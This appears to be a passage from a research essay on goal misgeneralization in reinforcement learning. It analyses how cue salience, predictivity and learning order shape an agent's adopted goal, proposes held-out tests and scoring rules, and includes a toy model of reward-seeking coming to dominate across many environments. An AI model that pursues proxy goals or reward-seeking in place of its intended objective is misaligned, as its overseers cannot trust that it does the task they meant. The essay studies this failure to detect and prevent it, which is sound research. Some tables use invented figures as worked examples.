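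The two-cue calculation used earlier to explain takeover can also show how training in several environments reverses an early lead. Suppose an agent trains in ten environments at once. Each has its own local cue with a salience of 1, and a general cue with a salience of 0.2 works in all ten. If everything the agent learns about the general cue carries over between environments, that cue grows at a rate of 10 × 0.2 = 2. Let each local cue start at 0.01 and the general cue at 0.001. By the time a local cue has grown tenfold, the general cue has grown a hundredfold, and both are at 0.1. In the earlier example, learning stopped when the two cues added up to 4.2. At that point in this example, the general cue is at 3.6 and the local cue is at 0.6, so the agent follows the general cue in about 95% of conflicts. With a single environment, the general cue would have ended at about 0.003.

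Whether this counts against the learning-order inference depends on the threshold for having learned a cue. The inference fails at a threshold of 0.05, where the network learned the local cue first, but succeeds at 0.5, where it learned the general cue first. Broader use makes a strategy faster to learn and also decides which strategy wins, so the broad strategy will tend to be ahead already if the measurement is late enough.

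In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the required number of environments by a roughly constant factor. The same kind of relationship appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that varied in difficulty and in similarity to one another, assuming that reward-seeking gave an average advantage in skill and carried over at least as well as local skills did.

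No experiment has yet confirmed these laws, and the author calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic. The model assumes that every attempt is one of two kinds, that the effects of different environments add linearly, and that neither kind of skill helps the other. A commenter pointed out that the model also ignores the effort of learning a skill. If reward-seeking only works on top of local skill, an agent might do better by improving the local skill. The commenter added that arithmetic carries over between tasks but isn't a form of reward-seeking. So breadth may explain why general strategies spread, but it doesn't explain why reward-seeking in particular would.

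The free-energy formula gives another reason to expect a learner to adopt broad strategies. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a single pattern that does fairly well in many environments, such as acquiring resources, may be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each one. The idealised learner could then prefer the general pattern despite its higher regret. They did not test this possibility.

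Breadth can't explain the original CoinRun result, because running right and seeking the coin both worked on every training level. It would matter if the same agent also trained in mazes, where the coin might lie in any direction. Running right would then work reliably only in CoinRun, while the agent could learn to seek the coin from both games. Running right might still persist in CoinRun if it earned nearly full reward there before the agent had made much progress in learning to seek the coin. Geodesic modelled this sort of early lead. The outcome would depend on how fast the agent learned to seek the coin compared with how fast its reward in CoinRun levelled off.

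*Physics of RL* proposes settling such questions with small language models, in which researchers could measure or set the initial advantage, the speed of learning and the transfer between environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Applied to two competing strategies, it might show whether training still favoured the earlier one when the later one overtook it. But it wouldn't show what the agent would have done if it had learned them in the opposite order.

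### Whether the order is a cause or a symptom

The shared-cause objection would apply even if the first-learned feature consistently became the goal and was never replaced. Salience could affect the learning order, which in turn affects the goal. But salience could also affect the order and the goal separately, in which case changing the order alone would not change the goal.

Both diagrams predict that the first-learned feature will usually be the adopted goal. Changing the order while leaving salience alone would change the goal in the chain, but not in the diagram where salience is the shared cause of both. The free-energy formula is a mathematical example of a shared cause when the objectives are perfectly correlated, because a low λ makes a policy attractive early in learning and also keeps it in place at the end.

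Salience may also affect the goal in both ways, directly and through the order in which the agent learns features. Similarly, both influences shaped the internal representations of the small classifier that Lampinen and colleagues studied.

Ordinary training runs are not enough to distinguish between these diagrams, partly because few of the runs are informative. When one feature is much more salient than another, the network learns it first almost every time. In those runs, salience and order predict the same goal, so adding more of them does not help show which one causes it.

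When the features are closely matched, the order in which the agent learns them varies from run to run. But the starting weights that cause an unusual order may also directly favour the goal based on the feature learned first, as with the ten coin-first runs imagined earlier. Salience depends on the network, so it can differ between runs in the same environment.

A researcher might try to get around this by measuring salience in each network before training and adjusting for it statistically. This works only if the measurement is very accurate. Suppose the true difference in salience between two features has a variance of 1 across runs and alone determines the goal. A test before training measures this difference with an error variance of 1, and the gap between the features' onset times, put on the same scale, measures it with an independent error variance of 0.25. The best linear estimate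 of the true difference then gives the onset gap a weight of 2/3 and the test a weight of 1/6. In a regression, learning order would predict the goal four times as strongly as measured salience, even though the order has no effect on the goal in this example, because onset times measure salience more accurately.

The definition of onset can also produce a correlation with no causal meaning. If a feature counts as learned only once it strongly steers behaviour, the feature that ends up weaker may never count as learned. In the first run of the earlier two-cue example, the proxy ended at 4.0 and the intended cue at 0.2. With a threshold of 3, only the proxy has an onset time, so it counts as the first-learned feature because it ended up stronger. Order can predict the outcome only if the threshold is low enough for both features to cross it well before the outcome is settled.

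Reinforcement learning can make a feature more common when that feature contributes nothing to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple simulated policy in which each action had a hidden quality that determined its reward and a visible trait that did not affect it. Training made the trait more common when it tended to accompany high quality, and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. If no available action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population, closely matched these changes. In the equation's basic form, a trait's average changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, which here is reward.

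An observer who recorded only the trait and the reward would see them rise together and could easily conclude that the policy had learned to use the trait. Similarly, a detector for the end wall in a CoinRun network might strengthen early in training because it develops alongside the habit of running right, even if it doesn't guide the agent's movements. In that case, delaying the detector while leaving the habit intact would not change the goal.

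## Tests that show which goal an agent has adopted

To check whether the first-learned feature became the goal, a researcher has to measure the goal separately from the learning order. Training levels can't provide that measurement when both objectives earn the same reward there, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves. The researcher therefore has to test the agent on levels that distinguish the two objectives and were not used in training.

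### Building a held-out test

The test levels should break the correlation between the proxy and the intended objective and keep everything else familiar to the agent. In one game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, for example, a mouse searches for cheese in a maze with walls placed at random on about a quarter of the squares. The cheese is in the top-left corner in ordinary levels and can be on any free square in test levels. If the test had also changed the size of the maze, an agent might have missed the cheese because it couldn't navigate the new maze.

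Even moving a single object can make it harder to recognise. A CoinRun agent that has only ever met the coin beside the end wall may fail to detect one in the middle of a level. It would still count as pursuing the proxy, because the adopted goal is a matter of behaviour, but it would differ from an agent that detects the coin and runs past it. (With a language model, researchers can sometimes separate the objectives by changing what the model believes will earn reward. With a game agent they have to change the levels.)

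Test levels must stay out of training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to remove most of the goal misgeneralization, so training on even a few test levels could change the goal that the test is supposed to measure.

Test results can also leak through the researcher's choices. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) warns against using test data to choose between checkpoints, network designs or training settings. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), most of the gains that special training methods had shown on coloured handwritten digits vanished when researchers stopped using the test environment to make such choices.

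A researcher who infers the goal from learning order may be tempted to pick the checkpoint or onset threshold at which the first-learned feature happens to match the agent's behaviour in the test. To avoid this, the researcher can fix both in advance and make any remaining choices on a separate set of distinguishing levels. Testing every checkpoint is fine as long as the results do not affect the training or the choice of which checkpoint to report.

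### Three ways to separate the cues

The simplest test moves the intended target away from the proxy, as in CoinRun. This introduces no new objects and shows whether the agent follows the target. But an agent heading for the end of the level may touch the coin on the way, so touching it doesn't prove that the agent was pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the expanded paper on CoinRun, estimated how often an agent would run into a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than this baseline implied, so the coin apparently attracted them somewhat, although they generally ran past it.

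Moving the target can show that an agent has learned a proxy goal, but not which one. An agent that ignores the moved coin might be trying to move right or to reach the end wall, and it took a separate test with a permeable wall to distinguish these goals.

In a two-object test, the agent chooses between two objects that each carry one of the cues. In a later version of the maze experiment on colour and shape, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Both objects were placed randomly, so position could not explain the choice.

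Such a test shows only a relative preference. An agent that prefers the gem might still go for the line if the line were alone. The usual way of scoring the choice can also hide incompetence. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes the standard index for image classifiers that have to choose between shape and texture:

shape bias = n_s/(n_s + n_t),

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. A classifier that gave 8 shape answers and 2 texture answers in 1,000 attempts would score 0.8, the same as one that gave 800 and 200. Brown and Young avoided this problem in their mazes by also recording how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps, and they found that preferences were largely consistent across many pairs of objects.

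The two cues also need to be equally easy to find in the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard shape-texture images have texture all over the background as well as on the object, so a network could favour texture because there is more of it. The paper therefore recommends removing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy the network loses.

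They found that a standard version of the image classifier ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches of the image, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that one alteration may destroy more useful information than another. They measured how much each alteration blurred the differences between categories and compared alterations that did similar damage. In these comparisons, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy without texture than without shape. Since the team also replaced the shuffling with a smoother distortion, matching the damage may not explain the whole reversal. But a loss of accuracy doesn't show how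 much a network relies on a cue unless researchers also check how much useful information the alteration removed.

In a game, testers can remove the coin to see whether the agent can do without it, or remove the proxy to see whether the agent can still find the coin. Some proxies are hard to remove. For example, if the proxy is the right-hand side of the level, every level has one. Removal can also fail to reveal a strong preference for the proxy. In the two-cue model used earlier, suppose the proxy contributes 8 to the agent's choice and the intended cue contributes 4. The agent takes the rewarded action 98% of the time when the proxy is removed, as if it had learned the intended objective, but follows the proxy 98% of the time when the cues conflict.

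Each kind of test can miss what another finds, so it makes sense to combine them. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) does this for image classifiers, with separate scores for images in which the cues agree, conflict, or are individually weak or missing. An agent could similarly be tested on four sets of levels, with the proxy and the intended target together, with the two apart, with only the proxy, and with only the target. The levels with the two apart would show which goal the agent has adopted, and the others would help explain why.

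### Measuring pursuit of the proxy directly

An agent that has adopted the proxy and an agent that is stuck in a corner both earn low reward on distinguishing levels, because both miss the target. To tell them apart, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took two extra measurements. They checked the agents' reward on non-distinguishing levels to confirm that the agents could still play. They also calculated a proxy return on the distinguishing levels, which is the score an agent would have earned if the proxy had been the objective. The agents never received this score in training.

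The definition of proxy return depended on the game. In the corner game, an agent scored a point the first time it reached the top-left corner. In a second game, it scored a point for reaching a dish, which was on the same square as the cheese in ordinary levels but usually elsewhere in test levels. The third game rewarded opening chests, each of which used up a key. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The team found it difficult to define a proxy score for this game, so they used the average number of keys the agent was carrying. An average above three suggested that the agent was collecting keys for their own sake.

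The researchers trained agents with distinguishing levels making up 0%, 0.001% to 10%, or 100% of training, then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. With ordinary training, where this share stays fixed, agents earned little reward on the intended objective until the share reached the thresholds reported earlier, about 10% in the corner and key games and 1% in the dish game. The proxy return rose as the intended reward fell. Agents did well on non-distinguishing levels throughout, except for key-game agents that had never trained on them. Together, the three measurements show that the agents had kept their skills and were using them to pursue the proxy.

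In the dish game, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels pursued the proxy after 200 million steps but gradually stopped with further training. This fits the prediction that a better policy eventually replaces a simpler one if the simpler one earns any less reward. With smaller shares of these levels, extra training helped less and less, and 1.5 billion steps did not solve the problem. Researchers studying learning order therefore have to report when training stopped, since an agent might count as pursuing the proxy at one step and the cheese at a later one.

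The team mainly wanted to prevent the failure. They tried training methods in which an adversary picks levels where the agent appears to fall furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese falls short on distinguishing levels, so the adversary shows it more of them. When 1% of the underlying levels in the corner game were distinguishing, ordinary training failed, but all of these methods produced cheese-seeking agents. The most advanced method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the team tried. However, it relied on a program that calculated the best possible reward for each level exactly. When it had to estimate that reward from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game.

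These results also help validate the test by showing that it can produce either result. On the same levels, the same network tested as proxy-seeking after one kind of training and cheese-seeking after another.

An average over the test levels can hide the places where an agent fails. The researchers took one maze with a fixed starting point and tried the cheese on each of 122 free squares. Some agents reached it on most squares but missed it on others. The average also cannot reach 100%, because walls cut the cheese off from the mouse in about 7% of the corner game's test levels. The researchers used the agents trained only on distinguishing levels to show how much reward was realistically available.

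### Different goals from the same training

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the yellow-line experiment by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear in about half of the levels they sampled and the gem in only about a fifth. An agent that went for the yellow gem may often have done so when it could see no red line.

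They built a simpler version with a 5-by-5 maze, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat it many times. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 held-out levels. The seed determined both the network's starting weights and its training levels, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

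The researchers measured capability by the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent needed about 4, and an agent moving at random needed about 96. Reaching an object at all would have been too easy a standard, since even the random agent usually did so before the 500-step limit. They measured incidental contact by placing an invisible object in the maze alongside a yellow line. Agents stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so an agent that reaches one object first in 80% of levels may have a complete preference for it.

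Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem. A few had no preference but moved as efficiently as the rest. This matched the original finding. When the researchers changed the red line to green, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, and most were fully capable. Agents trained with the same procedure had adopted different goals, a difference that was largely undetectable with the original pair of objects.

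A single trained agent is weak evidence about what a training procedure produces. A larger sample can reveal rare behaviour that a small one would miss. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

This variation is useful for testing the learning-order inference, because learning order would have no differences to predict if every seed led to the same goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested agents after training had finished, so their results don't show whether agents with different goals had also learned features in a different order.

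### How a test can mislabel the goal

The apparent preference for colour over shape turned out to have a simpler explanation in how agents detect colour. A network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow combines full red and full green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and the reward is the same whichever it uses.

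Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed that this choice determined how an agent behaved in the test. The effect is easiest to follow on a black background, where a red line is invisible in the green channel and a green line is invisible in the red channel, while a yellow gem appears in both.

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Only the gem is visible | Both are visible |
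| Red | Both are visible | Only the gem is visible |

A researcher can draw different conclusions about an agent's goal from two tests even when the agent follows the same rule in both. Suppose an agent relies on the green channel and, when two objects are visible there, prefers the line. If it is offered a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem, and the researcher would conclude that it cares about colour. If it is offered a green line and a yellow gem, it goes to the line, and the researcher would conclude that it cares about shape.

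When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape seems to have mattered to it too. The researchers also trained agents on a red line, which appears in only one channel, expecting this to remove the ambiguity. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each, and they could not explain why.

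A wrong label can make a failed prediction from learning order look successful. Suppose a researcher compares colour with shape, finds that the network responded to colour first, and then sees the agent choose the yellow gem over the red line. The prediction appears correct, but the agent's rule actually concerns the green channel, and a test with a green line would have given the opposite result.

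The remedy is to test several versions of each cue. An agent that pursues yellow should choose a yellow object over red, green and blue objects of any shape. Offering each object alone is a useful control because it shows whether the agent can detect that object.

### A scoring rule

These results suggest a way to score a two-object test. Let P be the number of levels in which the agent reaches the proxy object first, and I the number in which it reaches the intended object first. The raw preference for the proxy is

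r = P/(P + I).

Let b be the rate of incidental contact, measured with an invisible object in the same kind of maze. An agent fully committed to the proxy would have an r of about 1 − b, and one fully committed to the intended object would have an r of about b. The corrected index stretches this range so that it runs from 0 to 1:

proxy index = (r − b)/(1 − 2b).

When b is 0.2, a raw preference of 0.8 becomes 1, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. The formula assumes that accidental contact is equally likely with either object. If one object is larger or tends to lie in corridors, each needs its own rate of accidental contact.

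Capability needs a separate score, because the index ignores levels in which the agent reaches neither object. One option is to compare the agent's average number of steps, T, with the averages for a random agent and for trained agents in familiar levels:

speed score = (T_random − T)/(T_random − T_familiar).

A score of 1 means the agent is as quick as it was in training, and 0 means it is no better than random. Researchers should also report the share of levels in which the agent reaches neither object. As Ramanauskas and Şimşek note, an agent that gets stuck in some levels can average 200 steps even though it needs only 4 in a typical level.

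The categories could then be as follows, with cut-offs that are a matter of judgement and that the researcher should fix before testing:

- **Incapable:** the speed score is below 0.9, or the agent reaches neither object in more than 5% of levels.
- **Proxy:** the agent is capable and its proxy index is at least 0.8.
- **Intended:** the agent is capable and its proxy index is at most 0.2.
- **Mixed:** the agent is capable and its proxy index lies in between.

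The counts below are invented. They describe four agents, each tested on 1,000 levels, with b = 0.2. The average time is 96 steps for a random agent and 4 steps in familiar levels.

| Agent | Proxy first | Intended first | Neither | Average steps | Proxy index | Speed score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 780 | 218 | 2 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | Proxy |
| B | 236 | 762 | 2 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.99 | Intended |
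| C | 510 | 488 | 2 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.99 | Mixed |
| D | 560 | 140 | 300 | 180 | 1.00 | −0.91 | Incapable |

For agent A, r is 780/998, or 0.782, and the index is (0.782 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.97. This is a moderately strong preference before the correction and an almost complete one after it. Agent D has the highest index of the four, but it fails to reach anything in 30% of levels and is slower than a random agent. It shouldn't be counted as proxy-seeking, because these results show a failure of capability rather than a goal.

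Agent C's mixed score could mean that it chooses at random or that it always goes to the nearer object. Sorting the levels by distance would distinguish the two. An index well above 1 means that the agent touches the other object less often than it would by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw signs of this in some agents trained on a red line, which may have been avoiding green and blue lines as if they were walls.

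The standard error of agent A's index is about 0.02 with 1,000 levels and would be about 0.10 with 50. These figures exclude any error in b and apply only to this agent. Testing on more levels can't show what another seed would have produced, so the number of trained agents matters separately.

Langosco and colleagues check capability in a more principled way, by calculating whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing a goal or if it is a simple device that reacts to whatever is in front of it. On a small grid with scripted paths, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so simpler measures such as speed are still needed.

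When a test moves the target, an agent can still reach both the proxy and the target. A CoinRun agent, for example, can pick up the coin while heading for the end of the level. The score therefore has to compare how often the agent gets the coin with the rate for an invisible coin and the rate for agents trained with the coin in random places. An agent is ignoring the coin if its rate is near the one for an invisible coin, and seeking it if its rate is near that of the agents trained with random placement.

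## Environments that vary the salience of each objective separately

To explain why an agent adopted one goal over another, researchers need to know how the two cues differed in training. In the experiment with coloured digits described earlier, colour was the more predictive cue and probably the more salient one, so the result could not show which difference mattered. Separating the two would take one set of environments that varies salience while keeping predictivity fixed, and another that does the reverse.

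In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) similarly criticize the theory of gradient starvation for combining a feature's predictivity and salience into one measure of strength. They call salience "availability" and built datasets that control it separately from predictivity. Their experiments used supervised learning, so they do not show what an agent would do, but the design can be adapted for agents.

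### Controlling each feature in synthetic data

Each example in these datasets has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for a "shortcut" feature and the other for a "core" feature. A program draws each number from a normal distribution with a mean of yμ and a standard deviation of 1, so the number's sign tends to match the label. The probability of a match, called predictivity, depends only on μ. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

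The researchers set each feature's salience when they turn the two hidden numbers into the network's input, a list of 100 numbers. Each feature gets its own random direction in this list, and a factor called amplification determines how far the feature moves the input along that direction. Doubling the amplification makes the feature more prominent without changing how often its sign matches the label. A second control, nesting, passes a feature through layers of a random network before adding it to the input. Nesting preserves the information, but the trained network has to undo more steps to recover it.

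To see which feature a trained network used, the team tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers. Let A_s be the share of the grid on which the network's answer matches the sign of the shortcut feature, and A_c the share on which it matches the core feature. Their measure of reliance is equivalent to

reliance = |2A_s − 1| − |2A_c − 1|.

Reliance is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. The subtraction is needed because even the less predictive feature carries some information, so making some use of it is not a mistake. Suppose the features conflict on half of the grid, and a network answers correctly when they agree and follows the shortcut in 80% of conflicts. Then A_s is 0.9, A_c is 0.6 and the reliance is 0.6. If the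 optimal classifier's reliance is −0.2, the bias is 0.8.

The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 throughout. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks preferred it if it was amplified more than the core feature. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in networks with no nonlinear steps.

Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for the trade-off in a wide network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the feature for which amplification times μ is larger. It therefore favors a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 over a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90 once the shortcut's amplification is 1.24 times as large. A shortcut with a predictivity of only 0.60 would need about 5 times the core feature's amplification. These figures are rough because the derivation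 assumes that the examples in each class lie close together. Lim and colleagues consider that kind of assumption somewhat risky, since real data are more scattered.

The team then repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, in which each object's colour carried one of the features. They varied a feature's salience by changing its object's pixel footprint, the number of pixels the object covers. The image classifier ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object's colour, even when it was less predictive than the smaller one's. In photographs of birds, networks relied more on the bird and less on the scenery when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour. Footprint is probably the easiest of these controls to use in a game, because a designer can redraw an object at a different size.

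### Cues that predict the label equally well

Another way to isolate salience is to make every cue perfectly predictive. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) did this in supervised learning, with images of simple shapes that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation. There were three labels, and in training all four cues always pointed to the same one. In the test, the cues pointed to different labels, so the network's answer showed which cue it was using.

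Three kinds of network all preferred colour. Two of them relied on it so heavily that their accuracy on every other cue fell to 33.3%, the level expected from guessing. The third, a convolutional network, also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The preferences varied little across ten sets of starting weights. When the researchers left colour out, scale became the preferred cue. Scimeca and colleagues attribute such preferences to the fact that more weight settings implement a simple cue, an explanation that does not involve learning order.

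The same test gave a less clear result on photographs of faces. Networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender or age, but these three cues together did not fully account for their accuracy when all the cues agreed. The networks had apparently found a cue that the researchers had not labelled. An agent might also learn an unlabelled cue, so an experiment on agents has to allow for the possibility that neither of the designer's two cues became the goal.

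It also helps to test each cue as both the intended and the unwanted one. *Learning from Failure* (2020), a supervised study, reports that an unwanted cue reduced accuracy only if it was easier to learn than the intended one. Colour interfered with learning to recognise digits, but the harm disappeared when the researchers made colour the intended cue and the digit the unwanted one.

### Feature strength in language models

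A 2026 study of language models tested the same idea on many more features. In one example, a model learned to separate Spanish text containing code from English prose. When it was then given Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language.

The study covered 37 features, including capital letters, emotional tone and lying, which gave 663 usable pairs. Each pair can be correlated in two ways (Spanish can go with code or with prose, for example), so there were 1,326 contests. Each feature has a strength s, chosen so that the classifier's average log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B are about s_A − s_B. If A has strength 5 and B has strength 2, the difference is 3, and the odds that the classifier follows A are about 20 to 1.

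The author compared fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own weights, with linear probes, which leave the model unchanged and fit a simple classifier to its internal activity. Feature strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted the winner of a held-out pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. But the rank correlation between the two methods' feature strengths was only 0.63. A feature's strength for a probe depended mostly on how much it changed the model's average activity. Fine-tuning was far more sensitive to small planted marks, such as a random string inserted once, than this change would suggest. Salience can therefore depend on the training method even when the network is the same.

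In a few cases, reversing the correlation between the two features changed which one the model learned to sort by. The fine-tuned model sorted passages by mood when the confident ones were happy and the hedged ones sad, but by confidence when the confident ones were sad and the hedged ones happy. A single strength for each feature cannot explain this change. The change occurred almost only with fine-tuning, and usually when the two features were correlated in the model's internal activity, but the author found no conclusive explanation.

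AI tools carried out much of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The author's main worry was the process that generated the passages. Results were also unstable when features were closely matched. About 40% of those fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly everything, and retraining sometimes changed which feature won. The study measured which feature won but not when the model learned each one, and the author lists reinforcement learning as future work.

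### A maze with two cues

An agent version needs a game in which either of two cues is enough to find the reward. One option is a set of small mazes without dead ends, like those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, with two objects in each. Each object consists of a red bar and a blue bar drawn across the same square, and each bar can be vertical or horizontal. In training, both bars are vertical on the object that gives a reward and horizontal on the decoy, which gives none. Reaching either object ends the episode. The orientation of each bar predicts the reward perfectly, so an agent can succeed by following either color.

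In a distinguishing level, one object has a vertical red bar and a horizontal blue one, and the other has a horizontal red bar and a vertical blue one. The object the agent chooses shows which bar it follows. Here red is the proxy and blue is the intended cue, but these labels don't affect training as long as the cues are perfectly correlated.

The design also makes it easy to reverse the correlation. Half of the agents can train with a rewarded object that has a vertical red bar and a horizontal blue one, and a decoy with the colours swapped. If the preferred colour changes with the pairing, as it did for some features in the language models, one salience value per cue will not be enough to predict the goal.

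Reversing the pairing also helps to expose a cue that the designer might overlook, the combined shape of the bars. An agent could respond only to this shape and ignore colour. In the original pairing, it would see a vertical mark on the rewarded object and a horizontal one on the decoy. In a distinguishing level with bars of equal length, it would see a cross on both objects and have to guess, so its score would be mixed. In the reversed pairing, both training objects look like crosses, so the agent cannot learn the task without telling the colours apart.

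The length of each bar controls its salience. If each square of the maze is 16 pixels wide, the bars could be 4, 8 or 12 pixels long. A longer bar covers more pixels but predicts the reward no better. The researchers should check that the shortest bar is still visible in the image the agent receives. They could also repeat part of the experiment with brightness instead of length, in case the result holds only for size.

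### Measuring salience with single-cue runs

Changing a bar's length changes its salience, but the length itself does not measure salience. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of noisy classification tasks, notes that availability is hard to define uniquely. Some researchers measure how easily a simple classifier can read a feature from an untrained network, and others measure the complexity of the rule that uses it. A more direct measure for testing the learning-order inference is how long the network takes to learn a cue when no other cue helps.

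In a single-cue run for red, the direction of the red bar identifies the rewarded object, while the blue bars point in random directions, so only red is useful. The onset time could be the first training step at which the agent chooses the correct object in 70% of held-out levels, where guessing would give 50%. Runs for blue work the same way.

Onset times from runs where both cues predict the reward cannot replace this calibration, because the cues may interfere with each other. *Complexity Matters* (2024), another supervised study, separately varied a misleading feature's complexity and its correlation with the label. Networks took longer to learn the core feature when the misleading one was simpler or more strongly correlated. A late onset for blue in a combined run could therefore mean that blue is hard to learn or that red slowed its learning.

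Suppose, with invented figures, that the average onset time for both red and blue bars is 800,000 steps at 4 pixels, 400,000 at 8 pixels and 200,000 at 12 pixels. The two colours should match if the bars are drawn the same way, because a network with random starting weights has no built-in preference for either. A difference would suggest that something else in the picture, such as the colour of the walls, was making one bar easier to see. There would be no reason to expect a match between cues of different kinds, such as a colour and a location, so only calibration could show which settings made them equally salient.

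The single-cue runs also test whether the agent can learn to use each cue at all. If an agent never learns to use a 4-pixel blue bar when it is the only cue, then ignoring that bar in favour of a red one doesn't show a preference.

### Crossing the salience settings

The main experiment trains agents on every combination of red and blue lengths, with the cues perfectly correlated. The table shows blue's onset time divided by red's in the invented example. Red is more salient where the ratio is above 1.

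| | Blue, 4 pixels | Blue, 8 pixels | Blue, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 4 pixels | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red, 8 pixels | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red, 12 pixels | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In each combined run, the researchers record which cue the agent learned first and then test which one it adopted as its goal. The cues are equally salient in all three combinations on the diagonal, but the agent learns both four times as fast with 12-pixel bars as with 4-pixel bars. If only relative salience matters, the share of agents that adopt red should be about the same in all three. The two combinations with a ratio of 2 should also have about the same share as each other.

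The order is most likely to vary between seeds when the cues are closely matched, so combinations with a ratio near 1 are more informative than those with a ratio of 4. The language-model study also suggests focusing on closely matched cues, because making the weaker feature more intense reversed 58% of the near-ties in fine-tuning but generally did not reverse clear wins. It would therefore make sense to add bar lengths that give ratios slightly above and below 1, and to train more agents at those ratios. Some of these agents may fail to learn either cue reliably, as many of the language models did, but excluding them would distort the results.

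The experiment would need a modest amount of computing time. If each run took 40 minutes on a graphics processor, as in the simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 20 single-cue runs for each of the six settings would take 80 hours. Training 50 agents on each of the nine combinations would take another 300 hours, and the share that adopted red in each combination would have a standard error of at most 7 percentage points. Training half of these agents on the reversed pairing would add no computing time, but the estimate from each half would be less precise.

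Varying each objective's salience separately can show how closely the adopted goal follows salience, but it cannot rule out salience as a shared cause of the learning order and the goal.

### Varying predictivity

A second cross adds training levels in which the two cues conflict. Let c be the share of levels with a conflict, and q the share of those in which the reward follows blue, the intended cue. Then

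predictivity of blue = 1 − c(1 − q)

predictivity of red = 1 − cq.

With conflicts in 10% of levels, researchers can change the relative predictivity of the cues without changing how often they conflict:

| Share of conflicts in which the reward follows blue | Predictivity of blue | Predictivity of red |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 75% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 0% | 90% | 100% |

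In the third row, the cues are equally predictive, as in the main experiment, but the agent sometimes sees them disagree. If its preference differs from that of agents trained without conflicts, the conflicts themselves affect the goal.

The researchers can repeat these settings with red more salient, the two equally salient, and blue more salient. For each salience ratio, they would look for the difference in predictivity at which half of the agents adopt red and half blue. If agents resemble the classifiers that Hermann and colleagues studied, blue will need a larger advantage in predictivity when red is more salient.

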